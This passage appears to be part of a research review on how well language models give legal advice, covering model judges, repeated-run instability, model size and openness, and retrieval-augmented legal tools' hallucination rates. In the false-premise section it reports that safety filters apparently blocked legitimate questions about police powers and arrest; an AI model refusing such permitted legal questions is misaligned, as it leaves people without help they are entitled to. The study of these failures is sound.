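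The correlations in the second row show that a good judge for one task can be a poor judge for another. Shi and colleagues had three legal experts grade a sample of answers, then compared their scores with those of three possible judges. On case analysis, GPT-5.1's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.81, about the same as Gemini's. On consultation, the correlation for GPT-5.1 was only 0.47. The researchers chose Gemini, but a team that had tested its judge only on case analysis could reasonably have picked GPT-5.1 and used it to score consultations. The sample included at least 10% of the questions in each legal domain. If it included a similar share of the 60 consultations, the consultation figures may rest on very few cases.

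*AppellateGen* (2026), which tests how well models write appeal judgments, similarly found that a single automatic judge agreed with legal experts more on some measures than on others. Four experts reviewed 50 cases. The rank correlation between their scores and the automatic judge's was 0.77 for consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency of the facts. For a separate yes-or-no style label of the predicted outcome, kappa was 0.452. The study calls this substantial agreement, though researchers more often call a kappa at that level moderate.

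Even when the criteria are clear, how closely automatic scores match lawyers' judgement depends on which model does the scoring. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) asked two groups of Korean lawyers whether answers to 44 problems covered each legal issue and reached the right conclusion on it. The lawyers agreed strongly with each other. Gemini and GPT models also agreed well with the lawyers, but weaker open models did so only to a limited extent.

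Earlier checks also gave mixed results. Model judges matched experts on 95.5% of the decisions tested in DLawBench and 98% of the statute checks in LegalHalBench, but the judge in the Colombian study missed about four in five of the answers that experts found useful. Model judges seem to do best when someone has already turned the legal question into a narrow factual one, such as whether an answer mentions a particular document, which takes much less judgement than deciding whether an answer is useful.

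### Polish examiners and model judges

A professional exam is an unusually demanding test because official examiners mark the answers by the standard they apply to people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the exam that lawyers take to join Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part, in which candidates get two hours to analyse a case and draft a judgment.

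The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, where problems included incorrect citations, invented content and weak argument. The examining committee's assessments often differed from those of the model judges. Before the exam, the researchers had tuned their systems on five past papers, and the good results on those papers suggested the models would do better than they did.

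Karp and colleagues argue that legal answers must always be correct, not just correct on average, so a model judge that is usually right isn't good enough. That standard is too strict for comparing models, where occasional mistakes may balance out, but it is more reasonable for deciding whether a particular judgment or piece of advice is fit to use. Their evidence is also narrow. The written part has one case, so the committee marked few texts, and writing a judgment differs from advising a tenant. The result is a good reason to test a model judge against the relevant professionals before trusting it, but it doesn't prove that every model judge fails.

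They also cite research on the biases of model judges, which include a preference for long answers and for text written by models, and sensitivity to the order of the answers. Such biases don't always decide the outcome. When Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between its own answers and the fire officials', it preferred its own only 17.5% of the time, even though it had been given the right provisions before answering.

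### The right order and the wrong score

A high correlation between automatic scores and lawyers' scores is good evidence that the automatic scores rank models as lawyers would, but almost no evidence that they show which models meet a pass mark. Suppose lawyers give three models 60, 50 and 40 points, and the automatic scores are 80, 70 and 60. The order is the same and the correlation is 1. But if a company requires 70 points before it offers a model to the public, two models pass on the automatic scores and none pass on the lawyers' scores.

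The Korean fire-safety study has the data to check automatic scores against human marks. Two of its authors marked GPT-4o's answers by hand, using the official answers and the relevant provisions. They were not legal specialists, but their marks agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

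The automatic judge agreed with the human graders on 88.3% of the answers, with a kappa of about 0.74. It was stricter than the graders, passing 62.1% of the answers while they passed 72.0%. The graders accepted 28% of the answers it failed and rejected only about 1.4% of those it passed.

This judge would be useful for picking out answers that are probably right, but it would underestimate the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points. It marked replies down most when the official answer was short, because it tended to penalise detail that the official answer didn't contain. The few answers it wrongly passed included general ones that didn't name a necessary body, such as the Ministry of National Defence. Such answers would be of little use to a client who needs to know which office to contact.

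The Colombian judge was also too strict, but other judges may be too lenient, so researchers have no standard correction to apply. They can estimate the error by having lawyers mark a random sample of the same answers. For rubrics, they would also need to check the decisions about dangerous errors separately, because those decisions are few and a judge could get most of them wrong without lowering its overall agreement much.

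### The same question asked twenty times

All these methods score one answer from a model, which may answer differently next time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured this with 500 hard questions based on American federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, and to change the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. The tested models then had to say which party should win.

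The researchers asked each of three models every question 20 times, in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. This should make the answers as repeatable as possible. A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party.

| Model | Questions with changing conclusions |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
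| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

o1, which was also tested on 50 of the questions, changed its conclusion on 14 of them (28%). Its temperature is fixed at a higher setting, so that figure isn't strictly comparable. The causes of the instability are uncertain because the companies don't publish how their systems run. One possible cause is that different servers round numbers slightly differently, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and so change everything that follows.

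A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found none of the analysis unsound. The model had given the arguments different weight in each answer. A rubric that rewards good reasoning could therefore give both answers high marks, even though they would leave a client with opposite expectations about winning. On questions that divided the judges, either conclusion may be defensible. Presenting one confidently, without mentioning that the case could easily be decided the other way, is the more serious fault.

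Asking a model each question once doesn't show whether it would answer the same way again, and an average over many questions can stay steady even when individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly every time, and each of the other 40 correctly 70% of the time. Its expected accuracy is 88%, and most single runs would score within a few points of that, but a client can rely on getting the right answer to only 60 of the questions. If two clients ask the same one of the other 40, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one.

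Measuring consistency by similarity of wording can still miss a contradiction. Le compared each model's two explanations of an article, giving 70% of the weight to automatic measures of meaning, phrasing and length, and 30% to a human rating of whether the meaning had stayed the same. If the second explanation differed only in saying "two years" instead of "six months", the automatic scores would hardly change, and only the human rating could be expected to catch the difference.

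The percentages from the appeals cases are probably too high for everyday consultations, because a deposit question often has a clear answer in a statute. But people usually use chatbots with settings that allow more variation, and they word the same problem differently. The models date from 2024, so the figures don't show how stable the models of late 2026 are. PLawBench and LexRubric tested newer models, but their main results give a single score for each model, with no range across repeated runs. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme have published their questions and code, so a developer could run the same test on a current model before offering it to the public.

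## Whether larger and closed models give more reliable advice

A developer also has to decide which models to test. An open-weight model can run on a law centre's own computers, so clients' messages don't have to go to another company. A closed model is easier to set up. Closed models also lead many recent legal benchmarks, but that doesn't show that they do better because they are closed or large.

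### Four differences that studies mix up

Any two models usually differ in several ways at once. Comparisons of legal advice often mix up four of them:

- **Size:** the number of parameters, which developers often put in the name. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion.
- **Generation:** when the developer trained the model, and with which methods.
- **Access:** whether the model is open-weight or closed.
- **Relevant training:** how much the model has learned from text in the client's language and about the client's law.

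Keeping a model closed does not in itself make its advice more reliable. GPT-5.5 would give the same advice if OpenAI published its parameters. Closed models may still be better on average, because the companies that spend the most on training often keep their best models closed. If so, the difference comes from the spending, and an open-weight model developed with similar resources should do about as well.

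Size can affect answers directly, since a larger model can store more of the text it rarely saw in training, such as a minor statute. To measure this effect, researchers need models that differ in size and little else. Only models from the same family come close, because a developer usually trains them on similar data and releases them together. If researchers compare a large American model with a small Chinese one, the result also depends on the two companies' training data and methods.

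Even within a model family, total parameter counts can be misleading, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, fewer than Qwen3-4B, which uses all 4 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can only guess how much of those models' lead comes from size.

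### What size does within a family

LegalHalBench, the Chinese benchmark from *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, allows a fairly clean comparison of model sizes. Llama 3.1 405B did better than Llama 3.1 70B, but it still got only 5.0% of its statutes right in every respect, compared with 1.6% for the smaller model. It also scored slightly higher for the relevance of its statutes (6.6 against 6.4 out of 10) and the truthfulness of its advice (8.7 against 8.4).

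Qwen2 7B, a Chinese model with less than a fiftieth of the largest Llama's parameters, scored 7.5% on the same test without extra legal training. It had probably learned from far more Chinese text. But its relevance score was 5.6, lower than either Llama model's. It was better at reciting provisions but worse at describing law that helped with the question, so the ranking depends on which ability a developer cares about.

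*LexAgentHallu* also reports that performance improves with size, but one of its two examples mixes size with model generation. One of the benchmark's hallucination rates fell from 0.931 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.754 for Qwen3.6-27B. The rate for Qwen3.5-27B was in between, and its difference from Qwen3.6-27B can't be due to size because both models have 27 billion parameters. In the other example, which isolates size better, all five hallucination measures fell at each step in a series of models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

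Closed families offer indirect evidence, because companies sell models in tiers and the dearer ones are presumably larger. In DLawBench, the test with simulated clients, Zhang and colleagues included several tiers from the same generation. On resolution, the score for how well a model's memo corrects the client's facts and settles the legal issues, they found large gaps:

| Family | Higher tier | Lower tier |
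|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | Pro: 0.472 | Flash-Lite: 0.307 |
| Qwen3.6 | Max-Preview: 0.435 | Flash: 0.285 |
| Claude 4.6 | Opus: 0.433 | Sonnet: 0.376 |

The gaps for Gemini and Qwen are larger than the gap of 0.138 between the best closed model in the test, GPT-5.5 (0.562), and the best open-weight model, Kimi-K2.6 (0.424). Kimi-K2.6 also scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cheapest tier of a closed model may therefore give worse advice than a good open-weight model. This matters for clients who use free chatbots, since companies may keep their most expensive models for paying users.

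### Legal questions with a false premise

A larger model isn't always better at detecting a client's mistake. Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026), in *AdversaRiskQA*, tested this with 100 legal questions and others on health and finance. They had GPT-5 draft the legal questions from answers on Law Stack Exchange, an online forum, and checked them by hand. Each question includes a confident false statement followed by a request for information. For example, one starts with the claim that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason, then asks who authorises a search warrant. GPT-5-mini judged whether someone reading the reply would realise that the statement was false.

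Some replies were unusable, for example because they were empty or repeated the question. The researchers first counted these as wrong, then repeated the comparison without any question that had produced an unusable reply. Judging by the published percentages, this left 60 of the 100 legal questions. The table combines their basic and advanced questions.

| Model | All 100 legal questions | 60 remaining questions |
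|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 78% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80% | 88% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 93% | 93% |

On all 100 questions, GPT-5 led clearly and the open-weight models showed no consistent trend with size. On the remaining 60, the Qwen models improved with size, and the largest beat GPT-5 by only two questions. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models differed by one question, despite a sixfold difference in total parameters. That may be because they use much closer numbers of parameters for each token, about 3.6 and 5.1 billion.

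Which column is more useful depends on how each kind of failure affects the client. The first column combines empty replies with replies that get the law wrong. An empty reply gives no help, but it doesn't mislead anyone, and the client can ask again or go elsewhere. Many of the failed legal replies were to questions about police powers, detention or criminal liability, and Szelestey and colleagues suspect that safety filters blocked them. That would be a serious weakness in a chatbot for people who have just been arrested.

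The test is also harsh because it fails replies that ignore a false premise, even when the answer doesn't depend on it. For example, a reply that correctly explains who authorises a search warrant fails if it ignores the remark about identification, and five of the six models failed that question. OpenAI's models may also have had an advantage, because GPT-5 helped write the questions and a smaller OpenAI model judged the replies. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 90–95% of a sample, which makes a large bias unlikely, though the sample included only 20 of the legal questions.

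In a related test, *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) gave models misleading legal text, and GPT-OSS models did poorly. On an index of how well a model keeps to what it learned in training, GPT-OSS 120B scored 43.1% and a smaller Llama 3.1 model scored 78.2%. One proposed explanation is that models trained to reason at length tend to build an argument around the text they receive instead of checking whether it is right. The result shows that larger models are not always more robust. It doesn't show that size made GPT-OSS easier to mislead, because the models also come from different companies and were trained differently.

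### Training on the relevant language and law

Comparing the same model before and after legal training is the cleanest test of what the training does. In LegalHalBench, extra training raised the share of fully correct statutes from 7.5% to 27.4% for Qwen2 7B and from 6.5% to 38.4% for GLM4 9B. Both gains are much larger than the one from using the bigger Llama model. But the relevance score of Qwen2's statutes rose only from 5.6 to 5.9, so legal training can make a small model much better at citing the law exactly without much improving its choice of which law to cite.

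Models sold or published as legal specialists have done badly in broader tests. LegalOne-8B came last of the 26 models in DLawBench, with a resolution score of 0.076. Only about 27% of the factual claims in its memos had a basis in the conversation or the case. Chen and colleagues found that leading general models beat most of the legal ones in their rubric-based test of Chinese legal questions.

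These results don't show that legal training is useless or harmful, because legal models are often small and may be built on older general models. DLawBench includes no general model known to be as small as LegalOne-8B, so it can't show whether legal training helped or hurt that model. Chen and colleagues also mention size and training methods as possible reasons for the gap. But the cause may not matter much to a developer choosing among finished products, and these results are a good reason not to trust a model just because it has "legal" or "law" in its name.

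The client's jurisdiction can also change which model is better. On DLawBench's Chinese cases, Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.500 to 0.468, but Claude Opus 4.7 was ahead overall, 0.440 to 0.424. The overall score is the average of the Chinese and American results, so Kimi-K2.6 must have scored about 0.35 on the American cases and Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.41. Relevant training probably explains some of Kimi-K2.6's higher score on the Chinese cases, but not all of it. GPT-5.5 also did better on the Chinese cases than on the American ones, so the American cases may be harder.

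### Newer generations

DLawBench tested successive versions of several models, and every newer version did better than the one it replaced:

| Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: 0.499 | GPT-5.5: 0.562 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: 0.433 | Claude Opus 4.7: 0.440 |
| Kimi-K2.5: 0.397 | Kimi-K2.6: 0.424 |
| GLM-5: 0.365 | GLM-5.1: 0.418 |
| MiniMax-M2.5: 0.264 | MiniMax-M2.7: 0.319 |
| DeepSeek-R1: 0.272 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 0.415 |

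Some of these gains are small, and later versions may also be larger models. But DeepSeek's open-weight models improved by 0.143 in less than a year and a half, slightly more than the gap between Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5. A study that compares a new closed model with an open-weight model from the year before could therefore find a large difference unrelated to whether the models are open or closed.

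A newer model can do better on one kind of test without doing better on another. In the Colombian study, Manrique and colleagues found that accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions rose from 0.790 for GLM 4.6 to 0.856 for the newer GLM 5.2. Clients need a model to produce the right answer, but the correctness of the two models' written answers was almost the same, at 0.387 and 0.389.

### Open-weight and closed models in Colombia

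Manrique and colleagues also compared closed and open-weight models. On the multiple-choice questions, the five closed models averaged 0.804 and the ten open-weight models averaged 0.716. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038 in a one-sided test), but the open-weight group includes several models from 2024, while most of the closed models are newer.

Leaving out the older models hardly changes the gap between closed and open-weight models, so model age explains little of it in this study. Among the eight models released since late September 2025, the four closed ones average 0.859 and the four open-weight ones 0.782. With so few models, though, the averages depend heavily on which ones the researchers included.

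The individual scores are more useful to someone choosing a model. On multiple choice, the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 0.856, statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, while Amazon's closed Nova Lite 1.0 scored 0.584 and came second to last. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly better than every other model. But GLM 5.2's multiple-choice score alone overstates how close it is to the best closed models. On written answers, its correctness was 0.389, lower than that of all four recent closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had beaten on multiple choice.

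### Real questions from Bangladesh

*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) used questions closer to what clients ask. The 250 questions came from "Know Your Rights", a Facebook group with more than 200,000 members where verified legal professionals answer the public. In one, a woman whose husband has divorced her by triple talaq, a form of Islamic divorce, asks about her rights to their joint property and how to claim maintenance. Family and property law were the most common subjects. The researchers left out posts that were mainly emotional, raised several unrelated questions or used a lot of dialect, so the questions are somewhat clearer than those a chatbot would receive.

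Two closed models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek R1, were asked to answer in Bengali in at most five sentences and to cite Bangladeshi law. The published scores cover 50 of the more complex questions. Three Bangladeshi lawyers, who didn't know which model had written each answer, rated factual accuracy, completeness, conciseness and clarity out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the answers on the same criteria.

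| Model | Lawyers: overall | Lawyers: factual accuracy | Model judge: overall | Model judge: factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini (closed) | 4.25 | 4.37 | 3.61 | 3.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 3.96 | 4.11 | 3.77 | 3.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 3.55 | 3.59 | 3.27 | 2.88 |
| Llama 3 70B (open-weight) | 3.38 | 3.49 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

The lawyers rated both closed models significantly higher than both open-weight ones. They also preferred GPT-4.1 Mini to Gemini 2.0 Flash, although only one of the two statistical tests found that difference significant. The model judge put Gemini first by a small, non-significant margin. It scored GPT-4.1 Mini 0.64 points lower than the lawyers did, but the other three models only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower. The judge is also a Google model, and a preference for Gemini might explain part of this, or it may have missed qualities that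 the lawyers valued. BERTScore, the automatic measure of similar meaning, was even less useful. Its scores ranged only from 0.684 to 0.690, and GPT-4.1 Mini, which the lawyers rated highest, scored lowest.

Size probably doesn't explain the closed models' lead. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small version of GPT-4.1, and although DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as Llama 3 70B, the lawyers' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Training in Bengali is a more likely explanation. Aftahee and colleagues describe Gemini 2.0 Flash as trained on a range of South Asian languages, and a model that reads Bengali poorly could misunderstand the question or explain the law badly. Llama 3 70B was also about a year older than the two closed models. The study is good evidence that these two closed models gave better answers in Bengali, but weak evidence about open-weight models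 in general.

The errors are more worrying than you would expect from the average scores. Aftahee and colleagues report invented case citations, wrong legal procedures and advice that could harm anyone who followed it. They don't say how many of these errors there were or which models made them. They planned to have the lawyers label each answer as safe, usable with caution, or dangerous, but the published results don't include those labels. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 4.37 for factual accuracy, but a few of its answers may still have been bad enough to make someone lose a home or a claim. A model with a lower average could be safer if its mistakes were mostly minor.

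### Canadian answers to forum questions

*Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions* (Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a gap between open and closed models. Law students and professors applied Canadian law to answer 323 questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit, and GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answer contradicted the expert's. The study reports the contradiction rates only in a chart, which shows that GPT-4 Turbo did best and that the two open-weight models, Mixtral-8x7B and Command R+, did worse than the closed ones.

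Li and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 an article to use in its answer. Choosing the article from only 850 documents that legal experts had cited worked about as well as searching the whole web. In one case, a 16-year-old had left after hitting another car with a door. With web search, GPT-3.5's answer was that the damage might be too minor to report, but the expert considered it a hit and run. GPT-4 Turbo did better than any of the models that received an article, but GPT-4 cost up to 60 times as much as GPT-3.5.

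The comparison is limited because GPT-4 judged answers by a model from its own family, and because the questions didn't always say where the person lived. In the study's main example, someone whose father took the family dog during a divorce doesn't mention a province or country, and the expert answers under Ontario law. A model could give correct advice for another place and still contradict that answer. The models are also several generations old now, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

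### Which differences are large and which are confounded

The table brings together the most informative comparisons. The metrics differ, so the numbers in one row can't be compared with those in another.

| Models compared | Study and metric | Scores | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B and 405B (2024) | LegalHalBench: fully correct statutes | 1.6% and 5.0% | Little |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B (2025) | Szelestey and colleagues: false premises corrected, all legal questions | 63% and 63% | Little |
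| Qwen2 7B before and after legal training (2024) | LegalHalBench: fully correct statutes | 7.5% and 27.4% | Nothing, but the training targeted this metric |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 (2025–2026) | Zhang and colleagues: resolution, 0–1 | 0.499 and 0.562 | Perhaps size |
| Ten open-weight and five closed models (2024–2026) | Manrique and colleagues: multiple-choice accuracy | 0.716 and 0.804 | Generation, size, training |
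| DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 Mini (2025) | Aftahee and colleagues: lawyers' overall rating, out of 5 | 3.55 and 4.25 | Size, training in Bengali |
| Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 (2026) | Zhang and colleagues: resolution, 0–1 | 0.424 and 0.562 | Size, training |

The difference between a company's best and cheapest models is large in DLawBench, and so is the effect of legal training on exact citation. The best closed models also lead the best open-weight ones in several tests, and a developer who only wants the best available advice can act on that without knowing the cause. But no study separates the effect of having open or closed weights from the other differences between the companies. The lead also isn't universal, since the open-weight Kimi K2.5 was among the strongest models on the Chinese questions used by Chen and colleagues, scoring above 73%.

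Most of these models now have successors. Akarajaradwong and colleagues keep a public leaderboard for Thai law and add new models as they test them.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

To measure the effect of size, researchers would need several models from the same family and release, with the total number of parameters and the number active at a time known for each. To measure the effect of legal training, they would need to test the same model before and after that training, on a task it did not target. Whether a model is open or closed has no effect of its own, so researchers don't need to isolate it. A law centre would learn more by comparing the best open-weight model it can run with the best closed model it can afford, both released at about the same time.

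In each case, every model should get the same questions in the client's language, with the same instructions and length limit. The surrounding software matters too. When *LexAgentHallu* ran models in several frameworks, which control how a model plans its work and uses tools, the models' ranking changed markedly between frameworks. The judge should come from a company with no model in the test.

Researchers should also measure what a model knows about the law separately from how well it applies the law. To do this, Akarajaradwong and colleagues test every model alone, with a tool that searches the law in force, and when given the sections that the court relied on. If a small model does badly alone but well when given those sections, it mainly lacks knowledge, and a search tool may make up for that. If it does badly even with the sections, a larger or better-trained model may be the only solution.

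Such tests are also hard to repeat with closed models. In their audit of chatbots, Escher and colleagues tracked changes in behaviour over time by downloading 17 open-weight models released between October 2023 and June 2026. They used closed models only to describe current behaviour, because it is difficult to reconstruct what earlier closed chatbots would have said. A law centre can keep using the exact version of an open-weight model that it tested, but it may have to repeat the test of a closed model whenever the company replaces that version.

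## Whether access to legal sources removes the errors

Access to legal sources prevents many errors, but many remain. A search tool can make up for what a model doesn't know only if it finds the law that applies and the model then uses that law correctly. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a strict test of American legal research, AI systems can search the web and a database of court decisions, yet the best one gave complete answers with valid sources to only 56% of the questions.

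### How retrieval works

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, describe a typical set-up. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation. Their systems work in four steps:

1. Software divides the law into passages of 600 tokens (words or parts of words). Neighbouring passages overlap by 120 tokens, so a rule near a boundary is more likely to appear whole in one of them.
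2. A search program compares the question with every passage. One program, BM25, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. Another, E5, compares embeddings, so it can match a passage that expresses the same idea in different words.
3. The program selects the ten best matches.
4. The model receives those passages with the question and writes an answer.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

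The search may miss the right text. Das and colleagues measure this with claim recall, the share of the claims in the reference answer that the retrieved passages support. On the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, claim recall was 82–86% for BM25 and 65–67% for E5.

A model that hasn't been given the right law should say so, but many models use whatever comes closest. Demir tested this with 1,670 extracts from American court opinions, each citing a case. For each extract, the models could choose one of five descriptions of what the cited case had decided, or answer "none". All five descriptions were wrong, so "none" was always the correct answer. Six ordinary language models chose a wrong description 38–86% of the time.

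The search may also return text that looks right but doesn't apply. This happens easily in law because repealed statutes, overruled decisions and other states' rules often use the same words as the law in force. In the deposit example, section 40 might be split so that the model receives the rule on interest without the sentence that limits it to business premises. Nothing in that passage would show that the rule doesn't cover a home. A citation to it would lack warrant, as *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* uses the term, even if the model quoted the passage exactly.

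Finally, the model may depart from the text or misapply it. In the Korean fire-safety study, GPT-4o received the provisions it needed, but human graders still rejected 28% of its answers. Retrieved statutes also made little difference to the answers in LegalHalBench.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

Legal research companies once advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims by putting 202 questions about American law to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers registered the questions publicly in advance so that nobody could suspect them of picking ones the tools got wrong. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4, which had no access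 to sources.

They first labelled each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement made an answer incorrect, but leaving part of the question unanswered did not. They then labelled the correct answers by their sources:

- **Grounded:** the main claims cite sources that support them and apply.
- **Misgrounded:** a cited source doesn't support the claim or doesn't apply.
- **Ungrounded:** the main claims have no citation.

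Magesh and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. They call refusals and ungrounded answers incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was lower partly because it left most questions without a complete answer. Westlaw wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

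The researchers compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved to find the likely causes. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", the tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. Westlaw usually found relevant documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. In one answer, it presented a statement by the defendant as the court's view.

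The questions were deliberately hard, so the 17–33% range doesn't estimate how often lawyers received false answers in everyday use, but it does show that the advertising was wrong. The tools have changed since 2024, but people still rely on them too readily. Demir mentions that in October 2026 an American federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

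### Comparing the laws of fifty states

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested other tools from the same two companies, ones that search the laws of all fifty American states at once. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments. Government lawyers had compiled the reference answers over several months.

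Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly and Westlaw AI 58%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Lexis+ AI recognised only 29% of the state laws that existed, while Westlaw AI recognised 91%, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Westlaw AI's 300-character limit on questions forced the researchers to cut most of the context, which may have lowered its score.

STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. It gives the model each provision together with the definitions and cross-references it depends on, which probably explains part of its lead. When Afane and colleagues checked its apparent errors, they found that many were omissions by the government lawyers, and correcting these raised its accuracy to 92%. They didn't check the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so 83% is the fair figure to compare with theirs.

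### Counting false claims and flawed answers

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) has the most detailed recent results. The researchers combined two search programs with four models to make eight systems, which they tested on their own benchmark, ClaimRAG-LAW. It has 317 pairs of questions and answers, 149 in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the pairs from the text of the laws, and one legal expert checked them.

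Software divided every answer into claims and checked each one against the reference answer and the retrieved passages. A claim counts as hallucinated if neither supports it. This gives two rates:

- **Claim-level rate:** the share of claims that are hallucinated.
- **Answer-level rate:** the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

The strict version of each rate counts only claims that the evidence contradicts.

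This example uses the invented deposit reply and assumes that the search found sections 12 and 22 and the six-month limit. If the checker overlooks the wrong section number, three of the five claims (the interest, the two-year limit and the written demand) are unsupported or false, so the claim-level rate is 60%. Of these, the evidence contradicts only the two-year limit, so the strict rate is 20%. The reply counts as one flawed answer under both answer-level rates.

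| Search and model | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claim-level | GDPR: answer-level | Civil code: answer-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
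| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 13.7% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 32.1% |

BM25 with GPT-5 had a claim-level rate of only 1.5% on the GDPR, yet a fifth of its answers contained a hallucination. The reason is that its answers were long. If every claim had the same independent 1.5% chance of being hallucinated, the share of flawed answers would be:

1 − (1 − 0.015)^17.9 = 0.24

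The observed share was slightly lower, at 20.1% (30 of 149 answers), because half of the flawed answers contained more than one hallucinated claim. E5 with Mixtral had three times the claim-level rate but wrote much shorter answers, and its answer-level rate was almost the same. The claim-level rate is more useful to a client who needs only one fact, such as a deadline, while the answer-level rate is more useful to someone who acts on the whole answer.

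Both rates miss some relevance failures. About 50% of the claims that GPT-5 made about the GDPR with BM25 matched the reference answer. Another 47.5% didn't, but followed from a passage that contained part of that answer. Many of these are probably true and merely additional, while others may concern a situation the question didn't ask about, and neither kind counts as a hallucination. Das and colleagues take such claims as a sign that models misread or over-generalise relevant passages, but a claim that follows from a passage isn't a misreading of it.

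The civil code results for BM25 with Mixtral and Llama also need caution. BM25 should find the same passages whichever model it is paired with, but claim recall was about 65% for these two systems and 91% for the two with GPT models. Something else in the set-up must have differed, so the hallucination rates of 41.1% and 45.8% aren't a fair basis for comparing the models.

The strict rates are even weaker evidence. When the researchers compared the checking software with an expert's labels for the GDPR claims, the software found only one of the seven real contradictions, and only about one in 38 of the contradictions it flagged was real. Some strict rates are also higher than the ordinary ones, which can't happen if contradicted claims are a subset of hallucinated claims. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict answer-level rate was 16.6%, double the ordinary 8.3%.

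### A newer model and a different search

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 with passages retrieved by BM25 but worse with passages retrieved by E5. With E5, GPT-5 hallucinated in 36.2% of answers about the GDPR, compared with 20.1% for GPT-4. For the civil code, the rates were 22.0% and 9.5%. GPT-5's longer answers explain part of the difference, but a larger share of its individual claims were also hallucinated. E5 retrieved less of the necessary law than BM25, and GPT-5 may have been more likely to fill the gaps from its training.

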